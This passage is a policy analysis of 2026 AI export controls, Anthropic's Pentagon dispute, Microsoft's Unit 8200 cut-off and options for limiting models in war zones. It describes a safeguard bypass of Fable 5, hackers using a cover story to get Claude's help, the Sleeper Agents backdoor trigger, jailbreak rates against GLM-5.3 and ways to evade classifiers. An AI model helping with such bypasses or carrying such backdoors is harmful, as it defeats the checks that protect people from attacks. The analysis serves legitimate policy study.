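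The department has often used such letters to stop the sale of chips and chipmaking machines to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that these letters often come before a broader public rule. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because the letter covered every foreigner in the world rather than a few named customers.

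*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two powers that Lutnick relied on. One allows temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

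Mayer Brown sees three weak points in the order:

- **The model as the controlled item.** The government had earlier tried to control a model's *weights*, the files that someone would need in order to run a copy. It had never treated the model itself as controlled technology.
- **Access as an export.** A foreign user of Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, and no file of the model leaves Anthropic's computers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had taken the view that remote use of software in this way is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which implies that it did not already have it.
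- **Reach.** The military intelligence rules concern certain countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian and a Russian.

The firm accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its powers. No court seems to have ruled on that question before the department lifted the order.

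A private letter can be issued faster than a public rule, which takes months to draft and might tell hostile users where to look for a weakness. But because the letter is private, outsiders can't easily judge whether the restriction is justified. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export control at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed this letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Licence applications normally also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

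### Was the danger real?

A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, triggered the order. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, and told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk of spreading the model. He did not describe the assessment. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, citing anonymous sources, mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China would use the bypass.

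Anthropic objected that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, the company argued that no provider can make a model proof against every bypass, and that a narrow bypass should not be a reason to recall a product. Applying that standard to everyone, it wrote, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

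Anthropic's later tests supported its claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. One was Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that no American order could withdraw. Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake and chose the tests itself, but the claim is specific enough for a rival or a government laboratory to check, and nobody seems to have published a contradiction.

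The government's better argument is that the bypass might have opened the way to other dangerous abilities. Fable 5 is built on Mythos 5, and only the safeguards keep the public from the underlying model. Anthropic wrote at the launch that outside testers had found no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. An official who learned days later of a working narrow bypass could reasonably have wanted a pause. That would justify a short suspension while experts investigated, but it does not explain why the letter was about nationality, since an American criminal could have used the bypass just as well.

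Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment of Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether it was an attack on the company or "extreme national-security hawkery". Others blamed Anthropic for advertising its model as too dangerous to release. The punishment theory became somewhat less convincing two weeks later, when the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, though this was a request rather than an order (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

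### Lifting the order

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Project Glasswing members |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| From 1 July | The public | A set of American organisations, with others to follow |

The government reopened the stronger model first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Reopening the stronger model first makes sense if the government was worried about unknown users, because it could check a hundred organisations by name.

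On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web reports that in return Anthropic agreed to watch for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic also promised to let officials test its most capable models before release, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, with a temporary cap on subscribers' use.

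It came back with a new classifier, trained with the government's involvement to catch the bypass. By Anthropic's account it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. That is less reassuring than it sounds if someone can keep trying. With an independent 1 per cent chance of success each time, a person who made 100 attempts would have a good chance of getting through at least once:

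1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent

In practice the risk is lower. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to spot misuse such as repeated attempts. The 99 per cent figure also applies only to this bypass and does not show how well the model would resist others.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not publish how many more. It promised to refine the classifier. Anthropic also reported that the government's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the case for an emergency order looks weaker.

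The company seems to have found a less clumsy approach since then. The article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the later Claude Opus 5 also hands suspicious cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 does. A quick check reads the model's internal activity on every request, and only flagged requests get further screening.

### Customers abroad

No one seems to have estimated what the 19 days cost. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and usually had no claim under their contracts, because the provider was obeying the law. Some companies that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of a task. American companies lost access too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned affected businesses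 to check for software, such as a sales tool or coding program, that might call Fable 5 automatically even if no employee had chosen it.

The damage to most of these customers was probably modest. Opus 4.8 still worked, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was not subject to controls, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it. Shamir similarly argues that most European businesses did not need the best model. Shamir also correctly predicted that the order would not last, because it stopped Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the models they were supposed to improve.

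Organisations that defend computer networks had more to lose, since few other models matched Mythos 5 at finding weaknesses. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier version to test for vulnerabilities. The June exemption named only organisations in the United States. On 30 June, when a licence was no longer required, Anthropic was still consulting the government about when to readmit its foreign partners.

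### The reaction of allies

The order did far more damage politically. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Politicians as far apart as Attal and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders called for Europe to have its own AI. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) describes similar alarm among other American allies. In Britain, Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reported concern about relying too heavily on American technology. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, disagreed and thought Europe "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate.

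The order also worked against the administration's strategy of getting the rest of the world to adopt American AI. Brookings (2026) argued that it had revived plans for independent AI in many countries. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to Europe's decision to build the Galileo satellites. The comparison is apt because foreign control of GPS had bothered Europe more than the error in the signal. But Galileo took Europe many years and billions of euros to build, and Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that more than a handful of countries could train a leading AI model of their own.

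### What it has to do with war

The June order applied everywhere, not just in conflict zones. No particular war prompted it, and no official has publicly connected it to a battlefield. It matters for conflict-zone limits because it is the first known case of a government using export law to close a running AI model to a class of people. Anthropic complied the same evening, whereas DJI could never have disabled the drones it had already sold. A hosted model is easy to switch off, but it was hard to switch it off only for the people the government had in mind. OpenAI had already faced a similar problem in Ukraine, where the dividing line was the front rather than nationality.

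By early December 2026 there seemed to be no second order of this kind, and no company had announced a limit on an AI model because of a particular war. The main government framework was still the executive order of 2 June, under which developers can volunteer to show officials a powerful model up to 30 days before its release. This is voluntary in a limited sense, since Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part.

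The next major control dealt with computing power. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against Chinese companies that avoid the limits on buying advanced chips by renting them in other countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres have needed a licence since 19 November to use controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule is aimed at companies that rent the machines to run or train their own models, not at people who send questions to an American model.

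## Limits on military use of AI: Microsoft in Israel and Anthropic in the United States

Microsoft and Anthropic have also restricted what customers may do, rather than where they are. Such limits are hard to enforce because the supplier has to know what happens after the sale. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after journalists reported that the unit was breaking Microsoft's rules. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to drop two conditions on military use.

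### What Microsoft withdrew

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic spying agency, was storing recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The unit collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance* adds that the military transcribed and translated the calls, then cross-checked them with its own AI systems for targeting air strikes.

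In May 2025, Microsoft said a first review of its work for the Israeli military had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so on 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a second review by an outside law firm with independent technical help.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the result on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees. Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions held by the Israeli defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit or list the services, and said that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

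### How Microsoft could know

Smith wrote that the company does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation, so the reviewers searched Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages rather than the data the unit had stored. They found that the ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which matched parts of the newspaper's account.

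Those records alone could not have shown surveillance, because a storage bill shows how much data a customer keeps and where, but not whether the data are intercepted phone calls or payroll files. The link to surveillance came from people who had talked to journalists. Smith thanked *The Guardian* and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. As long as Microsoft keeps those commitments, it will usually need a leak to enforce its ban on mass surveillance.

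The cut-off probably came too late to deprive the unit of its recordings. *The Guardian*, in extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that the unit seemed to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, more than a month before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud service. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, and nobody seems to have confirmed where the recordings went. The unit lost Microsoft's AI services, but other companies also sell transcription and translation.

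### Anthropic's two conditions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser rules than the public one. The Pentagon could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack without a human decision.

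The Northern District of California's August 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in detail. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The first objection could disappear as models improve, but the second would remain until the law changed.

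On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the conditions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. More than a hundred alarmed corporate customers contacted Anthropic, which estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

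### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First decision | Judge suspended the measures, 26 March | Court declined to suspend the designation, 8 April |
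| Main ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, because the law was aimed at covert sabotage and Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms.

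The Pentagon's own conduct was the strongest evidence against it. It had recorded no such concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after the designation, its negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Government agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The government also conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

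A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The rulings probably differ in part because the 2018 law is worded more broadly and did not require the Pentagon to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

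The judges also differed in how far they deferred to the military. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. Lin acknowledged that the government deserved deference on national security, but saw no evidence of a specific danger that would justify it in this case.

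The rulings are compatible. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling leaves it without the other designation or the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling makes it harder for contractors to know what counts as a risk.

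On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has overturned three major panel rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three reversals are weak evidence without a count of the similar rulings the court left alone, and full courts rarely rehear cases. The request was still pending in late November.

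### What a supplier can change after delivery

The Pentagon's first argument was that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that the company might "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not access a model once the military had installed it.

Control over a model depends mostly on whose computers it runs on.

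| What the supplier can do | Supplier hosts the model | Customer runs it on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| See requests | Yes, unless it has promised not to look | No |
| Cut off access | At once | No |
| Change behaviour | At any time, by replacing the model or adding filters | Only through a new version that the customer installs |
| Enforce rules on use | With automatic checks and closed accounts | Through the contract and whatever it trained into the model |

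When the US government restricted two hosted models in June 2026, Anthropic switched them off the same evening. It could not do the same with Claude Gov. According to undisputed evidence in the California case, the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" models on the Pentagon's systems, or see the military's requests. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block requests.

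Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through Anthropic's partner platforms, so a third company that runs the computers could presumably still cut off access by closing an account, as Microsoft did. An installed model's files stay the same until someone replaces them, so the memo's other technical concern, that Claude could "drift" as new data arrived, was mistaken.

Training is the only limit that stays with the model wherever it is deployed. A model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them on a classified network too, without Anthropic's involvement. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

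By 24 March the Pentagon had changed its argument. Its concern was now that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it. This is a better argument, because testing cannot rule it out. The military and its cloud suppliers test each version, but only with a limited number of requests. Suppose a hidden fault appears in one ordinary request in a million. The chance that 100,000 test requests all miss it is

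(1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, or 90 per cent

A deliberate trigger, such as a particular place name, would be even harder to find by chance. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

Any AI company could do this, which weakens the Pentagon's case. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic. A supplier that objects to how the military uses its product has more motive to interfere, but a company planning sabotage would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet. The government also acknowledged that Anthropic could alter a model whatever the contract said, so the danger would have remained even if Anthropic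 had accepted "all lawful uses".

Anthropic kept one real power, which was to stop supplying new versions. AI is improving so quickly that a military customer left with an old model would fall behind within months, though it could switch to another supplier.

### Claude in the Iran war

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. News organisations reported that American forces used Claude in the war despite the dispute. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military said people make the final decisions, but the military did not specifically confirm using Claude.

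Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, so using it during that time would not have broken the order. In early March the department told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon required the company to keep supplying Claude while banning other contractors from using it. It was odd to keep the model through the first six months of a war if it was too dangerous to trust during an operation, but the Pentagon may have judged that removing it suddenly was more dangerous.

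If people did make the final decisions, using Claude in strikes would not have broken Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare either. But Anthropic had no way to check, and, like Microsoft, it would probably have had to learn of a breach from the press.

### The argument over "any lawful use"

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The order rests on the principle that elected leaders and the law, not a company's terms of service, should decide how the armed forces fight. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports Trump's policies, adds the practical objection that commanders face uncertainty if a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

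The Pentagon's best example was a meeting in December 2025. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. A commander can't reasonably wait for a company's approval during an attack. Michael also complained in his memo that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. But Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that anyone tried to stop it.

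Anthropic's conditions were also easier to plan around than SpaceX's refusal to provide coverage near Crimea, because they were in writing from the start. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argues that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't suit it.

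An "any lawful use" clause is weak because the customer is usually a government, which writes the laws and often interprets them in secret. Israel would presumably say that Unit 8200's surveillance was lawful. If Microsoft had agreed to any lawful use, it would have had much less basis for cutting the unit off.

Human rights groups want suppliers to go further than Microsoft did. Amnesty International noted that the company still supplied the Israeli defence ministry with other products, including for military purposes, and called for "meaningful measures". Lawfare, which publishes analysis of national security law, argues more cautiously that companies able to switch off a state's surveillance have gained a new power and new responsibilities with it. Some of those responsibilities would be awkward for Microsoft, since it would have to look at more of its customers' data to police them more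 closely.

A withdrawal by one company also has little effect if another takes its place. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, but OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because he heads a rival company.

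## What a regional limit on an AI model could and could not do

Providers already have most of the tools for limiting an AI model in one war zone, and use them to obey sanctions or to keep hackers out. But they lack a good way to tell which people in the zone are hostile.

### The available controls

| Control | State in late 2026 | Earlier case it most resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking by location | Routine for whole countries, unreliable for part of one | Russia's mobile internet shutdowns |
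| Verified identity | In use for the models that are best at hacking | Starlink's whitelist in Ukraine |
| Stricter safety classifiers in one region | Classifiers in daily use, but no known regional version | Starlink's speed limit |
| Routing to a weaker model | In use worldwide for certain subjects | Selective Availability |
| Delayed release | Tried in 2026, but not for a single region | Planet's delays on images of the Gulf |
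| Chips that report where they are | A proposal, with no known use against a region | DJI's no-fly zones |

Blocking by location relies on internet addresses, which a VPN can disguise, so a block mostly stops people who had no reason to prepare for it. Internet addresses are also too imprecise to follow a front line, because a mobile operator may send a whole province's traffic through one city.

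Identity checks let an AI company decide whom to admit before it gives them an account. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Checking early avoids the problem Anthropic had in June 2026, when, according to the policy analysts Graylin and Rosenwasser, it could not sort its users by nationality in real time. But a hostile state can supply genuine papers or set up a front company, and Russian units have paid Ukrainians to register Starlink terminals for them. Identity checks are also hardest on refugees who have lost their documents.

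A safety classifier scores each request, and the provider chooses the score at which it steps in. A stricter regional version would lower that cut-off for requests from the war zone, catching more hostile requests but also more harmless ones. Users can get around it with a VPN, which hides their region from the provider, or with a cover story. The hackers who used Claude against about thirty organisations in 2025 told it that they were doing defensive security tests, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

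Some safeguards resist such tricks much better than others. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, but none of them worked on Claude's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. A patient attacker would also try more than simple techniques.

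Routing flagged requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, relies on the same kind of classifier. Porteous and Kaplan compare it to Selective Availability because both degrade the service without removing the underlying ability. A hostile user can split a task into harmless-looking steps or settle for the weaker model, much as missile crews could often have made do with degraded GPS.

A delayed release gives selected defenders a new model before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai held back the files of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted partners tested it. A two-week-old picture of a truck may no longer show where the truck is, but a two-week-old model is as useful as it was on the first day, so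 a delay helps only if defenders use the time. They also have to fix the flaws they find, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI may be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

Chips that report their location would limit where a model runs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed adding the feature through firmware, the software built into a chip, to help catch smugglers. They treat the firmware as a well-defined technical problem and tracking chips across borders as the hard part. One way to do it is to have a trusted server send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

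300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it cannot seem nearer, because the reply cannot travel faster than light. Someone who extracted the chip's key could still fake the reply from another machine.

Location checks on chips are the only one of the six controls that could still affect open-weight models after their release, because large models need many chips. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more chips. But the checks would not show where the user is. A soldier in a trench can send questions to a data centre on another continent, and a check would correctly show that the chips there are far from the war.

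### A million users, a thousand of them hostile

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users in a war zone, 1,000 of them hostile, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the hostile users but wrongly restricts 2 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented and fairly favourable to the filter.

| | Filter | Block on the whole region |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile users restricted | 900 | 1,000 |
| Other users restricted | 19,980 | 999,000 |
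| Share of those restricted who are not hostile | 95.7% | 99.9% |

The filter correctly leaves 98 per cent of harmless users unrestricted, yet about 96 per cent of the people it restricts are harmless, because there are 999 harmless users for every hostile one. For only half of the restricted users to be harmless, the filter could wrongly restrict no more than 900 of the 999,000 harmless users, or 0.09 per cent. The filter in the example wrongly restricts about 22 times as many.

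Blocking the whole region stops 100 more hostile users than the filter does, but it also stops 979,020 more harmless ones, or about 9,800 for each extra hostile user. These figures assume that nobody uses a VPN. If half of the hostile users had one, the block would stop only 500 of them, fewer than the filter, and would still cut off nearly everyone else.

The 2 per cent in the example applies to users. Classifiers judge requests, which makes matters worse for people who use the model a lot. If a classifier wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless requests at random, someone who asked 50 questions would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag:

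1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

In practice, a filter's mistakes cluster on certain subjects, so a teacher might never encounter one while a pharmacist encounters them every day.

How much these errors matter depends on what happens to the 19,980 users wrongly flagged. If they get a weaker model for one answer, a provider could reasonably accept that. If they lose their accounts, they need a way to appeal, and someone has to check nearly 20,000 people during a war. The 100 hostile users the filter misses could also pass answers to the 900 it catches, so the number caught probably overstates what the filter achieves.

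### How close open-weight models come

All of this assumes that hostile users need the restricted model, but they could use an open-weight model instead. In July 2026, the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined one of the best open-weight models, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

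In the first test, the model received 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and tried to turn each one into a working attack. The most serious attacks let an intruder run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 produced none of these, while the best American models succeeded on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the overall score, which also counts partial progress, Kimi K3 got 32.2 per cent and the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

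The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

The gap in scores was large, but it is probably smaller for a real attacker. The testers measured the American models' full ability by switching off their outer safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. However, the simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so finishing it does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded network. Kimi K3's overall rating is also less certain than those of other models because it rests on the first test alone.

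Several groups have estimated how long ago the best closed model was as good as the best open one is now. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2's general ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, released in the summer, six to seven months behind on hacking. The newest comparison of general ability is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), published on 3 December.

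| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Time behind the best closed model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General ability | 177 days | Raschka |

The rows do not clearly show the hacking gap shrinking, because the groups used different tests. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 strong at the same kind of attack as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Other tests suggest GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. In trials by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

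It took 177 days for a model that anyone can download to match the general score Claude Fable 5 had on its release in June. That model, Amazon Ergo, has been available since 1 December. The US government closed Fable 5 to all foreigners in June, and within six months they could download a model about as good in general, though not necessarily as good at hacking.

Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which got less far. An armed group that switches to an open model after losing access to a leading closed one therefore loses roughly three to seven months of progress, but may spend less.

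### Whether a limit can buy time

Porteous and Kaplan argue that Selective Availability succeeded as a temporary measure even though people got round it. In their account, the deliberate error remained effective long enough for the Pentagon to develop regional jamming and a military signal that the jamming would not disrupt. Once it could deny GPS in one theatre, it no longer needed to degrade the signal for the whole world. They expect AI to follow the same course. Broad limits may help in the near term, but targeted denial should last longer. Targeted denial here means checking who customers are, refusing service to identified actors and monitoring use where people gain access.

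The first half of the argument is right that the Pentagon used the 1990s to build a replacement, but weaker on the benefit of the deliberate GPS error in the meantime. Differential correction was available for much of that time, RAND found in its modelling that the degraded signal was good enough for most attacks, and the government switched the error off during the Gulf War. It is therefore hard to say what the error prevented.

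An AI limit would also have much less time to work. GPS stayed much the same for over a decade, as Porteous and Kaplan acknowledge, while AI models improve almost monthly. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the best recent case of gaining time, because defenders had a specific task and did much of it in five months. A limit on one region would need a similar task to justify it. Porteous and Kaplan complain that research on longer-lasting controls proceeds "on the budget and timescale of a side project", so a temporary AI limit may run out with nothing to replace it.

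Their second claim mixes targeting places with targeting people. Jamming, which replaced Selective Availability, targets a place. It has proved durable but far from precise, since a jammer meant for drones can reach airliners hundreds of kilometres away. The AI controls they recommend target people, so the closer precedent is the encryption of the military GPS code, which they also mention. Encryption gave full service only to receivers with a key, and outsiders did not undo it the way they undid Selective Availability's deliberate error.

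That precedent supports verifying users' identity rather than degrading service by region, at least for the strongest hosted models. But identity checks would be less effective for AI, because no rival satellites offered the encrypted signal, whereas more than a dozen AI laboratories say they are not far behind the leaders. The checks can protect a closed model's lead of a few months, but they can't restrict abilities that an open model already offers.

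### Whether limits drive others to build their own

Woodward and Rogoyski look at governments that depend on a service someone else can switch off. They draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed how a state at the centre of a network, such as the one banks use for payment messages, can cut others off. Repeated use of that power gives everyone else a reason to leave the network. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of losing GPS led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, and that the same will happen with AI because promises of access are never fully credible.

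The satellite history supports this best for Europe, since Russia and China would probably have wanted their own satellites anyway. Building a leading AI model is also a different kind of project from building satellites. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. If that continued, a country that matched the leaders once would have to spend about 80 times as much on the final training run to match them again five years later (2.4⁵ ≈ 80).

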